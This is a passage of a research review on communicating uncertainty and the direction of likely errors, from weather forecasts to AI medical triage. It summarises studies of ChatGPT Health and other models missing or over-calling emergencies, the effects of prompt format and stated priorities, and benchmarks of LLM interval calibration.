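Ranges also helped people in three weather experiments, reported in Savelli and Joslyn's *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users* (2013). People who saw a range for the next day's temperatures were more decisive and better at spotting unreliable forecasts than people who saw one number. They also made better decisions about whether to issue a freeze warning. A forecast low of 36°F, for example, could come with an 80% range of 31 to 41°F, which includes the freezing point, or 34 to 38°F, which doesn't.

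But when the researchers drew the range as a bracket, 36% of participants took its upper end for the daytime high and its lower end for the night-time low. Joslyn and Savelli (2021) describe their attempts to prevent this in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*. They tried dashed lines, blurred ends, a more prominent key and a plus-or-minus sign, but people kept making the error at about the same rate. It almost disappeared when they replaced the drawing with text, which 94% of people understood. This is encouraging because chatbots mostly reply in text, but an assistant should still say what its range covers. A treasurer who read only "$66,000 to $152,000" might take the figures for the prices of a basic repair and a thorough one.

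Text may also be good enough for decisions. Joslyn and Savelli cite a shipping experiment in which people judging the risk from sea ice made similar choices whether they saw one of three kinds of graph, including a fan chart, or read a statement such as "30% chance of ice >1 m thick".

### Whether readers notice that a range is lopsided

People may make better decisions with a range without noticing its shape. The statistical model behind the bus forecasts allowed for skew, but Fernandes and colleagues didn't test whether riders noticed it. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) found that people's probability estimates were least biased with dotplots, of the displays it compared, but it used only symmetrical distributions.

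Readers who see only the two ends of a range seem to assume that the distribution between them is symmetrical. Joslyn and Savelli report that people assumed a bell curve in some experiments and about equally likely values in others. Suppose a builder reads that the second bolt has an 80% chance of holding between 9 and 14 kN, and assumes that all values in that range are equally likely. The builder would estimate a 26% chance that the bolt fails by 10 kN, when the actual chance is 50%. For the first bolt, with a range of 6 to 11 kN, the builder would estimate a 42% chance of failure by 8 kN, when the actual chance is about 30%. An assistant can prevent both errors by giving the median along with the range.

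For US tornado warnings, forecasters draw a polygon around the area at risk. Joslyn and Savelli explain that the danger inside it is usually lopsided, lower near the south-western edge and higher towards the north-eastern corner, because of the way tornadoes typically move. People tend to assume that the danger is about the same everywhere inside the polygon, but they understood the difference better when the map used colours to show the probability in each part.

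People didn't always act on this information. In two experiments, the coloured maps led people to take more protective action than the plain polygon did when the chance of a tornado was above 50% or 60%, but made little difference at lower probabilities. A family that thinks being caught unprotected is 20 times as bad as a needless trip to the cellar should take shelter when the chance is above about 5%, which is far below the level at which the maps made people more cautious.

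*Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025) tested ways to show people what supporters of the opposing political party think. It suggests that showing individual answers along with the average may work especially well when opinions are highly skewed, and that readers tend to mistake the ends of a range for fixed limits. These ranges described differences between people rather than uncertainty about one quantity, so the results apply to an assistant's forecast only by analogy. They still support showing the long side of a distribution as individual cases, such as "of 20 repairs like this, about 4 would cost more than $152,000".

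### Words that point up or down

An assistant can also suggest a direction without giving a range. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reviews research on what he calls directionality. "There is a chance" and "it is possible" draw attention to an event happening, while "it is doubtful" and "it is not certain" draw attention to it not happening. People who have to explain why a tennis player has a chance of winning mention her strengths, while those who have to explain why it is uncertain that she will win mention her opponent's.

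In an experiment by Teigen and Wibecke Brun, people advised a patient on a new and controversial migraine treatment. Nearly all recommended it when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain". Yet people took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30% to 35%. Among those who saw only a numerical probability, 58% recommended the treatment.

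That is a very large effect for a change that left the stated probability the same. Marianne was imaginary, so the effect on real patients could be smaller. But if the two phrases lead a patient to different choices, they can't both be right for her, given how she weighs the risks and benefits. An assistant could fairly describe a 15% chance to the woman with stomach pain as "some possibility" of an emergency, which may push her towards the hospital, or say "it is quite uncertain that this is an emergency", which may keep her at home.

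Readers can have good reason to respond to direction. Research by Marie Juanchich and colleagues, which Teigen cites, found that people tend to call an outcome "probable" if its chance has risen from 30% to 60%, but "not certain" if it has fallen from 90% to 60%. A human speaker's choice of phrase can therefore help a listener infer whether the chance has risen or fallen. A language model may use one phrase rather than the other for no such reason, but the user will still read a recommendation into it.

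The effect can grow when someone consults two advisers. If both call a rise in share prices "rather likely", people conclude that it is more likely than either adviser said, but if both call it "not completely certain", people conclude that it is less likely. Someone who asks two chatbots the same medical question could raise or lower their estimate depending on the chatbots' wording, even if both gave the event the same probability.

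One-sided bounds can also suggest a direction. If 150 people come to a meeting, "more than 100" suggests a crowd and "less than 200" suggests a disappointing turnout. According to Teigen, researchers have rarely studied how people interpret such bounds, but he expects a listener who hears that temperatures will rise by "at least 1.5 degrees" to think of a figure close to 1.5, because the speaker would otherwise have named a higher minimum. A company that hears "at least $100,000" may therefore understand that the bill could be higher but expect it to be only slightly higher. In the earlier example, bills that exceeded $100,000 did so by $57,000 on average.

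The seriousness of an outcome can also change what a probability word means. Doctors may soften bad news by saying that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Teigen reports that patients often recognise such understatements, but that people who take them literally can be misled. A patient used to this tact may take "possibly appendicitis" to mean "probably", while giving "possibly indigestion" its ordinary meaning. If an assistant used "possibly" for a 15% chance in both cases, this patient would overestimate the risk of appendicitis.

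Labels such as "high risk" can also mislead people. One health authority proposed using "high risk" for any medical risk above 1%, but students and even doctors think it means about 40% to 50%. In another experiment, people judged complications that affect 2 patients in 1,000 to be worse when they were labelled "high risk" than when they were labelled "low risk", even though people could see the exact figure. Teigen suggests that communicators may need to alternate between complementary descriptions to give a balanced picture. For the woman with stomach pain, that could be "about 15 in 100 people like you have an emergency, and 85 don't".

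### Warnings that state the consequences

Some weather services now issue impact-based warnings, which describe what a storm may do as well as how strong it will be. Most people learn more from "falling trees may block roads" than from "gusts of 110 kilometres an hour". An assistant that explains what a night's delay could do to an inflamed appendix does something similar.

People easily confuse how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. US hurricane maps show a cone that widens over the forecast period because the storm's path becomes less certain. Joslyn and Savelli describe experiments in which people took the widening cone to mean that the storm would grow and do more damage. A third of the professional forecasters in one study made a similar error, reading deeper colours on a rainfall map as heavier rain when the colours showed a higher chance of rain.

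Researchers themselves don't always distinguish probability from severity. *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation Research* (2024) criticises a pair of experiments about oil rigs in the path of a hurricane. To answer correctly, participants had to assume in the first experiment that a rig more likely to be hit would not suffer more damage, and in the second that it would.

Colour-coded risk levels deliberately combine probability and severity, so an assistant that labelled its advice "amber" would leave the woman unable to tell how much of the warning was about each. Separate sentences for the probability and the consequences would avoid this. People can also misread the order of the colours. When people ranked the colours of the former US terrorism alert system from most to least threatening, 58% put them in a different order from the one its designers intended.

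None of these experiments compared a warning that describes consequences with one that gives only the hazard. They are evidence about how to word a warning about consequences, but not about whether describing the consequences changes what people do. An experiment to test that would have to measure choices as well as concern, because a warning could worry people more without changing how they act.

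### False alarms and warning fatigue

An adviser who allows for one kind of error being worse than the other will often raise false alarms. A person who goes to hospital three times on an assistant's advice, each time with a 15% risk of an emergency, has a 61% chance of finding no emergency on any visit, and may reasonably start to doubt the assistant.

Joslyn and Savelli report from their own laboratory's research that numerical probabilities appear to counteract the harm from false alarms. This makes sense, because someone who read "15%" has less reason to feel misled by an unnecessary visit than someone who read only "go to hospital". *Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe* found that organisations interested in such forecasts reported a fairly high tolerance for false alarms, but the sample was small and respondents may have overestimated their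 own patience.

Users can also switch an AI assistant off. In an experiment that UC Irvine researchers described in 2025, people had access to a deliberately annoying AI assistant and were not very good at judging when to use it. Someone who turns off warnings after several false alarms may therefore lose useful ones too, which is another reason to warn people only when the warning could change their choice.

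### Trust is a poor substitute for good decisions

Stating uncertainty doesn't seem to destroy trust. In weather experiments by Joslyn and LeClerc, people trusted forecasts that included numerical uncertainty more than single-number forecasts, and made better decisions with them. The same laboratory later found these advantages among both graduates and people with no more than a high-school education.

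In those experiments, trust and decisions improved together, but wording can raise trust without adding information. Teigen cites a study in which people trusted a manager who said "it is very uncertain" more than one who said "I am very uncertain". The first phrase attributes the uncertainty to the world rather than to the speaker. An assistant that always used it might gain trust by hiding gaps in its own knowledge.

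People also tend to count a forecast as correct if the outcome falls anywhere inside the range, even exactly on its edge, and as wrong if it falls just outside, whatever level of confidence the forecaster attached to the range. A well-calibrated 80% range should miss one time in five, so an honest assistant would regularly look wrong. It could avoid this by giving wider ranges, but people often regard those as less informative and less expert. Training a model on users' ratings could therefore make its ranges too wide or too narrow.

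Preferences are equally unreliable. *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers* reports a survey and interviews in which many users of epidemic forecasts found statistical intervals hard to interpret or apply and preferred graphs and short briefings. That preference matters if it leads them to ignore the intervals. But Joslyn and Savelli cite a study in which how easy people thought a graph was to understand had almost no connection with how well they understood it. In the bus experiment, one of the best displays was a cumulative curve, a format that earlier researchers had thought too confusing for the public. Companies testing error-direction reports should mainly measure whether users make good decisions given the consequences they face, and treat ratings as secondary.

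### Telling people how an AI system errs

Experiments with AI advice have mostly dealt with uncertainty in general. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) reports that people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain an AI's prediction was. The UC Irvine researchers also found that people made better decisions when the AI's confidence more reliably indicated which of its answers were right. Under some conditions, a less accurate AI could lead to more accurate human decisions if its confidence was more informative. These results support honest confidence figures, but the AI didn't report which way its answers might be wrong.

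An AI's error rates give some information about which way it is likely to be wrong, but the right rate to use depends on the question. Suppose 1,000 people with stomach pain consult an assistant, and 150 of them have an emergency. It sends 120 of those 150 to hospital, along with 100 people who have no emergency, and tells the other 780 to stay at home. Its false-negative rate is 20%, because it missed 30 of the 150 emergencies. Its false omission rate is about 4%, because 30 of the 780 people it told to stay at home have an emergency. A hospital that wants to know what share of emergencies the assistant misses needs the first rate, but a woman who has just been told to stay at home needs the second, and the first might alarm her needlessly.

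Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues that tested what happens when people learn the false omission rate. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two imaginary lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers varied whether an AI system had also read the scan, what it had found, and whether jurors learned how often it was wrong.

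| What jurors read about the brain bleed | Share who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI read the scan | 56% |
| An AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| An AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned its false omission rate | 33% |
| An AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Learning the AI's error rate lowered the share who blamed the radiologist by about 17 percentage points when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed. Bernstein thinks that people tend to assume AI is always right, and that knowing it makes mistakes makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. That seems plausible, but it is less clear why knowing the error rate should help a radiologist who agreed with the AI. Jurors who learn that the AI seldom misses a bleed may conclude that this one was unusually hard to see, but if they learn that it often does, its agreement with the radiologist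 ought to count for less. The effect may therefore depend on how high the error rate is, and it would be risky to assume that disclosing it always makes people more lenient.

The jurors received the right kind of information, an error rate for the AI's particular answer, but they used it to assign blame for someone else's decision after the outcome was known. The woman with stomach pain has to make her own decision before anyone knows the outcome, and she may use the same figure quite differently.

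The study also suggests that AI could make doctors too cautious. If a radiologist who overrules an AI alarm is much more likely to lose in court, ordering another scan is the safer choice for the radiologist, even when the alarm is probably false. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment with 282 mock jurors, in which nearly 75% again blamed a radiologist who read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. The share fell to about 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. This experiment didn't vary what jurors knew about the AI's errors, so it supports the earlier finding about blame but doesn't test the effect of disclosure.

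### Advice that gets lost between the chatbot and the user

An error-direction report also has to get through to the user in a conversation. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, such as an internet search. Doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario.

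When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right action 56% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 45%. They were no better at choosing what to do than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

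In real conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of cases, often because users had left out important details. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and users added symptoms later in only 7 of those. Users then listed a relevant condition only about half as often as the models had mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were right, and users were barely better than chance at picking out the right ones.

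Participants in every group, including the control group, tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was, so a chatbot that warned of the danger of under-triage would address a mistake people already tend to make. But nobody in the experiment received such a warning, and it would have given users one more thing to sort through. It would probably be easiest to notice in the same sentence as the advice, for instance "go tonight, because if I'm wrong, you will most likely only have wasted an evening".

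Saying which way an estimate is likely to be wrong could also help when users leave out details. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one chatbot conversation ended with advice to lie down in a dark room and the other with advice to seek emergency care. An assistant told only about a bad headache could say that its estimate is too low if the pain came on suddenly, just as it could say that 15% is too low after recent surgery. That would also prompt the user to supply the missing detail.

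Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, using GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Today's models are far more capable and may ask better questions, so the losses could now be smaller. Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between a model's medical knowledge and what its users take away. They also repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. A company that tested its warnings only on simulated users could easily conclude that people understood them when they didn't.

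The same design could directly test reports of which way an assistant is likely to be wrong. Researchers could give everyone the same chatbot and tell half of them which mistake was more likely and what the consequences of each would be. They would have to count under-triage and over-triage separately, because in a group that underestimates urgency, a warning that frightened everyone into seeking faster care could raise the share of correct answers while also sending more healthy people to hospital. If participants also stated beforehand how bad they considered each mistake, the researchers could check whether the warning influenced the people who had reason to change their minds without influencing the others.

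## Stress tests of AI advice: which way the errors fall

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot feature for medical questions. OpenAI reported within weeks that about 40 million people a day were using it, according to *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), from the New York hospital group Mount Sinai. Mount Sinai researchers began testing the feature's advice two days after the launch. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) counted the feature's errors in each direction in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

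The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. Three doctors judged the urgency of each of the 60 cases on a four-level scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. In half the cases, the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The researchers put each case to ChatGPT Health 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as a lack of insurance, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms.

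The study's supplementary tables give these results for the 30 cases with a single right answer.

| Right advice | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | Not possible | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48% | 52% | Not possible |
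| All clear cases | 480 | 66% | 9% | 25% |

### What the overall figure hides

Across the whole test (bottom row), ChatGPT Health was right two-thirds of the time, and its mistakes were mostly on the cautious side, since it over-triaged 119 times and under-triaged 43 times. But a patient with an emergency who relied on these overall results would be badly misled, because the system sent such patients to hospital less than half the time.

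Emergencies had little effect on the average because they accounted for only 64 of the 480 responses. They are probably even rarer in ordinary use. If one question in 100 concerned an emergency and the error rates stayed the same, overall accuracy would be about 69%. Missing every emergency would then lower it by only half a percentage point.

The mix of cases in a test can also inflate a model's score. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy across six models, but half of its 50 cases were emergencies. A program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50% on that test and 13% on the clear cases in the ChatGPT Health study.

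Errors can only be over-triage when patients should stay at home and only under-triage in emergencies, so the middle urgency levels are a better guide to which way a system tends to err. When patients needed a doctor within a day or two, ChatGPT Health over-triaged 35 times and under-triaged twice, so it had no general tendency to keep people out of hospital.

The direction of the errors depended heavily on the illness. ChatGPT Health over-triaged heart complaints in 22 of 64 responses and under-triaged them in none. The only lung complaint among the clear cases was a worsening asthma attack, which it under-triaged in 28 of 32 responses. Those 28 were most of the 33 missed emergencies, and the other five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The model's explanations of the asthma case sometimes mentioned a warning sign, such as raised carbon dioxide,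 and then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

The 52% figure therefore comes from only two illnesses. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), one of the journal's reviewers objected to this and added that the 16 variations had so little effect on the answers that the study was not really 960 separate tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook emergencies as well, including stroke and anaphylaxis, and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to hospital in all 128 responses. Across all six illnesses, it missed the emergency in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Neither percentage is a good estimate for emergencies in general, because the true rate depends on how many emergencies develop gradually, as the asthma attack did.

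Test results also changed the errors. When mild cases included test results, the share that ChatGPT Health over-triaged fell from 95% to 34%. In emergencies, the share it under-triaged rose from 47% to 56%, but with only 32 responses with test results and 32 without, this could easily be chance. If the rise is real, reassuring results made the advice less urgent in emergencies as well as in mild cases.

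A statement such as "this assistant tends to be too cautious" would be accurate on average but dangerous for someone with asthma. OpenAI could have warned users more specifically, for example that the advice may be too cautious for a mild complaint without test results but not cautious enough for a worsening condition.

Stated confidence was a poor guide to whether the advice was right. The researchers asked for a confidence percentage with every answer, and it averaged 79.3% when the advice was right and 76.1% when it was wrong. That small difference seems to reflect some cases being easier than others. *Peer Review File* reports no detectable link between confidence and accuracy among responses to the same case.

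### Whether the test format caused the misses

OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Pulse, a publication for health professionals. The prompt was unlike an ordinary chat. The researchers told the model to use only the information in the message, explain itself in at most 150 words, and choose one letter from A to D even if it would normally ask questions first.

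Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much these restrictions mattered. In an experiment first published in March, they gave five models an asthma emergency they had devised, 25 times with the forced letter and 25 times in free text. With the letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended it every time. The other two, both Claude models, recommended it every time in both formats.

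The first version of the paper had a blunter title, *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, but its scenarios were the group's own. The October version adds an experiment in which six models answered the original 60 cases, and the result reversed. Overall accuracy was 81.8% with the original prompt and 78.7% in free text. On the four emergency cases behind the 52% figure, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt and 50% of the time in free text. When the researchers kept the free-text version of the patient's message but asked for a single-letter answer, the under-triage rate was 21%.

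The 50% figure may overstate how badly free text did. In every free-text answer that counted as under-triage, the model told the patient to get care the same day. The four-level scale has no such option, so the judges scored these answers as "within 24 to 48 hours". In 60% of them, the model also asked the patient to check something and said that whether to go to the emergency department depended on the result. This tells the patient what would make the advice too relaxed, which is part of what an error-direction report should do. A test that stops after one reply can't show whether the patient would do the check and go if needed.

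The prompt format can't fully explain ChatGPT Health's missed emergencies, because it missed 52% of them while six other models missed 17% with the same prompt. Results also varied between descriptions of the same illness. When it had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 did badly on the group's own asthma case but recommended emergency care in all 16 variants of the original study's symptoms-only asthma case. ChatGPT Health had recommended it in only one of those 16.

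A companion paper shows more directly how a test can push errors in one direction. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models the 60 cases, written in a patient's own style, in two formats that differed only in the request for a letter.

| Model | Letter: under-triaged | Letter: over-triaged | Free text: under-triaged | Free text: over-triaged |
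|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12 | 3 | 8 | 6 |

A developer who tested Gemma 3 4B with letters would warn users that it underestimates urgency, but one who tested it in free text would find no clear tendency to underestimate or overestimate. Letters also reduced this model's accuracy from 72% to 55%, whereas the larger Gemma model did better with letters.

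Much of the smaller model's tendency to understate urgency came from how the answer options were lettered. In 14 cases it was wrong when it answered by letter but right when it answered in free text. In all 14, the letter it chose stood for "see a doctor in the next few weeks" when the patient needed one within 24 to 48 hours. When the researchers attached the same four options to different letters, the model's accuracy rose to 70%, almost as high as in free text.

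The models' internal activity seemed to reflect the urgency of a case even when their answers were wrong. A simple classifier trained on each model's internal activity as it read the case could distinguish emergencies from other cases almost perfectly in both formats. In two of the three models, the signal was clearly weaker at the point where the model chose its answer. This is only a correlation, and when the researchers altered internal features associated with the letter format in Gemma 3 4B, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed.

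The later results don't support the simple rule, suggested by the asthma experiment, that forcing a model to answer with a letter hides its competence. Developers who want to tell users which way an assistant is likely to err should measure its errors in the kind of conversations those users will have, including follow-up questions.

### Similar rankings, different cut-offs

A model can miss an emergency because it doesn't recognise the danger, or because it recommends hospital only when the danger is very likely. Yamin and colleagues used the cases from the ChatGPT Health study to tell these two explanations apart. They tested six models at three reasoning settings each. In separate queries, they asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and for a yes or no on whether the patient should seek it.

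Their main comparison used 64 responses to clear emergencies and 512 to cases that clearly didn't need the emergency department. The models were very good at ranking the emergencies above the other cases, with areas under the curve of 0.95 to 0.99. An area of 0.95 means if we picked one emergency and one other case at random, the model would give the emergency the higher probability 95% of the time. When the researchers added the textbook emergencies and counted borderline cases as emergencies, the areas were still 0.88 to 0.94 at the high reasoning setting.

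The curve plots the share of emergencies caught against the share of other patients sent to hospital unnecessarily, at each cut-off for sending people in. Lowering the cut-off catches more emergencies but also causes more false alarms. ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies, with false alarms in about 10% of the other cases. Models from other families caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies, with false alarms in 12% to 28% of the other cases.

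ChatGPT Health missed an emergency in 33 responses and raised a false alarm in about 51. A model at the worst end of both ranges would miss about 4 emergencies and raise about 143 false alarms. Anyone who considers a missed emergency more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary hospital visit should prefer even that model. Someone who considers the two mistakes equally bad should prefer ChatGPT Health, because it made about 84 errors in total, compared with about 147 for the other model.

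ChatGPT Health could over-triage most of the mild cases and still raise so few false alarms because the two studies counted different things as errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues counted a needless doctor's appointment as over-triage, while Yamin and colleagues counted only needless trips to the emergency department, and ChatGPT Health sent none of the mild cases there. It recommended seeing a doctor too readily, but often didn't recommend a hospital readily enough. In borderline cases where the doctors would have accepted either the emergency department or an appointment within 24 to 48 hours, it chose the appointment 73% of the time.

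Yamin and colleagues then compared each model's yes-or-no answers with its own probabilities to work out how it weighed the two mistakes by default. All the models treated a missed emergency as worse than an unnecessary visit, but the weighting ranged from moderate to strong. It also varied within a single model, depending on the reasoning setting. A company that shortens its model's thinking time to give faster replies, as OpenAI did in January 2026, could therefore unintentionally change how cautious its medical advice is.

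### Telling a model which mistake is worse

If a model's lean comes from its priorities, stating different priorities should change the lean. Yamin and colleagues told the models in plain language how serious a missed emergency was compared with an unnecessary visit, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. When told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, caught roughly 50% more of the clear emergencies without raising more false alarms. On the larger set of cases, it caught roughly 30% more, with slightly more false alarms.

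GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely at every reasoning setting. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models did so only when they reasoned before answering, and otherwise barely changed their cut-offs. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always moved their cut-offs in the right direction but not far enough, especially when the stated ratio was extreme. A hospital that told either Claude model to treat a missed emergency as 100 times as bad as a false alarm would get advice based on a smaller ratio.

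The way ChatGPT Health weighed missed emergencies against false alarms doesn't account for all of its misses. A model that only lowers its cut-off should raise more false alarms as it catches more emergencies, yet GPT-5-mini improved on the clear cases without raising more false alarms. Based on its probabilities, GPT-5-mini could also have caught more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did at the same false-alarm rate. No single weighting can explain that shortfall, and Yamin and colleagues suggest that the product may not have applied one consistently. They couldn't test the product because that version was no longer available and OpenAI had not disclosed its instructions or safeguards, so some of the gap may come from differences between the product and the underlying model.

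Their own test has the same weakness that Fraile Navarro and colleagues found in the original, because it allowed only a yes or no. If the models had answered in free text, they might have fallen at different points on the curve. The excellent rankings on the main set also depend on recognising slightly different versions of just two emergencies, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis.

Still, the effect of the stated ratios is good evidence that part of the lean was due to priorities, and that part is the easiest to fix. Yamin and colleagues recommend testing models under a range of stated priorities, because testing only the default may make a model look unsafe when it just needs different instructions. They also want systems to ask for the user's priorities or state a cautious default.

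### Newer models and other kinds of advice

More recent tests show that models differ in which way they tend to err. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports results for 150 responses to respiratory questions from each of three models. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 7 and over-triaged 8, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 14 and over-triaged 10, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 20 and over-triaged 11. The models over-triaged at similar rates, so most of the difference in accuracy came from under-triage, the dangerous error. Among the 50 high-risk responses from each model, under-triage ranged from 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 to 22% for Grok 4.1.

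*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a small British comparison, found errors in the other direction. ChatGPT and Gemini recognised all five emergencies and rated a kidney infection as more urgent than it was, whereas the National Health Service's online symptom checker missed one emergency, a sudden form of glaucoma. Five emergencies are far too few to establish a miss rate, because a model that missed one emergency in five on average would still have about a one-in-three chance of catching all five.

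A single sentence from the user can also change which way a model errs. In one of the checks by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care for diabetic ketoacidosis in all eight variants without reassurance from a friend or relative, but in only one of the eight with it. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. In the borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's advice changed more often after such reassurance, from 3% of responses to 13%. However, only 21 of the 40 changes the researchers counted were towards less urgent care, so reassurance did not consistently push its advice in one direction.

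None of these results shows which way the same models tend to err on financial or engineering questions. A model that sends too many people with sore throats to a doctor could underestimate a repair bill or overestimate the strength of an anchor bolt. Even within medicine, ChatGPT Health tended to err in one direction on heart complaints and in the other on asthma, so a financial or engineering assistant needs its own count of errors in each direction.

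That count would have to include the size of each error. If an assistant always gave the median for the earlier repair bill, a simple tally of overestimates and underestimates would show no lean, although its largest errors would be underestimates. For bolts, a tester could ask the assistant for the load that 95% of them should hold, then break enough bolts to see whether about 5% fail below it. If 15% did, the assistant's figures would be unsafe, and if almost none did, builders would buy more bolts than they needed.

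The wording of the question would also matter here. A typical bill answers "What will the repair cost?", but the answer to "How much should I set aside?" has to allow for a high one. An assistant that answered $152,000 to both would look far too pessimistic on the first question and about right on the second, at least for the company that loses more from a shortfall than from a surplus.

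## Tests of the ranges that AI models give for unknown quantities

The company with the repair bill can rely on an assistant's range of possible bills only if both ends are sound. Researchers usually test this by asking a model for ranges at a stated confidence level, such as 90%, and counting how often they contain the right answer.

### How often the ranges contain the answer

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) built FermiEval, a 500-question test, from a school science competition. One question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10 trillion), and answers only need to be right to the nearest power of ten. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model. The ranges the models gave should have contained the answer 99% of the time, but they contained it 65% of the time on average.

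Asking for a higher confidence level made almost no difference. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at the 95% level and 64% at the 99% level. Epstein and colleagues also used an interval score, which adds the width of a range to a penalty for missing (lower is better). At the 99% level, the penalty is 200 points for every power of ten by which the answer falls outside the range. GPT-4o-mini scored 238 and the other two about 320. A score of 238 implies that when GPT-4o-mini missed, the answer was on average about three powers of ten outside its range, although a few enormous misses could account for much of that.

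Their explanation is that a model has a full distribution of possible answers but uses only a slice of it in each reply. Suppose the slice holds 65% of the probability. It might run from the 10th to the 75th percentile in one reply and from the 30th to the 95th in another. A 99% range would then cover nearly the whole slice and contain the answer about 64% of the time (0.99 × 0.65), while a 90% range would contain it about 59% of the time. Both figures are close to GPT-4o-mini's results.

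If this explanation is right, each range covers one tail less fully than the other, but which tail is random, so the model has no consistent direction of error to report. A user could correct for this by asking the same question many times, then taking the 5th percentile of all the lower ends and the 95th percentile of all the upper ends as a 90% range. Epstein and colleagues proved that this method recovers the model's full distribution if their explanation holds, but they report no experiment with it, and the full distribution could itself be wrong.

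Newer models do better, at least on forecasts. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) gave 11 models 1,000 questions drawn from the news, such as the size of the world's silver shortfall in 2025. The models could search about 320,000 older news articles before giving a 90% range. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the answer 79.1% of the time, Grok 4's 76.4% and GPT-5.4's 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 came last with 61.5%. For most models, the ranges contained the answer over 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000, which is about the size of the company's repair bill.

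These results also depended on asking for a 90% range. When the prompt didn't specify a level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68%, and its interval score (calculated on a logarithmic scale) worsened from 7.3 to 11.4. Claude Opus 4.6's results changed by similar amounts. Few people who ask a chatbot for an estimate will specify a level.

Models did far worse on population statistics. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could replace the experts analysts consult when data are missing. They asked 11 models 400 questions about health, personality and jobs, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% ranges contained the true figure between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. The rate was about 43% for Claude Opus 4.5, 20% for GPT-5.2 and under 10% for the small Claude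 Haiku 4.5. The larger models' estimates were also closer to the truth, with a typical error of about 23% for Opus and 90% for Haiku.

### Whether more reasoning helps

Hobor and colleagues compared low, medium and high reasoning settings and found that more reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy or coverage. It made the ranges wider relative to the estimates, but they were no better calibrated overall. GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 71% to 39% between the low and medium settings, but the model hardly improved further at the high setting. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do better with less reasoning, but at the low setting it gave no usable answer to about a fifth of the questions, and those it did answer tended to be easier.

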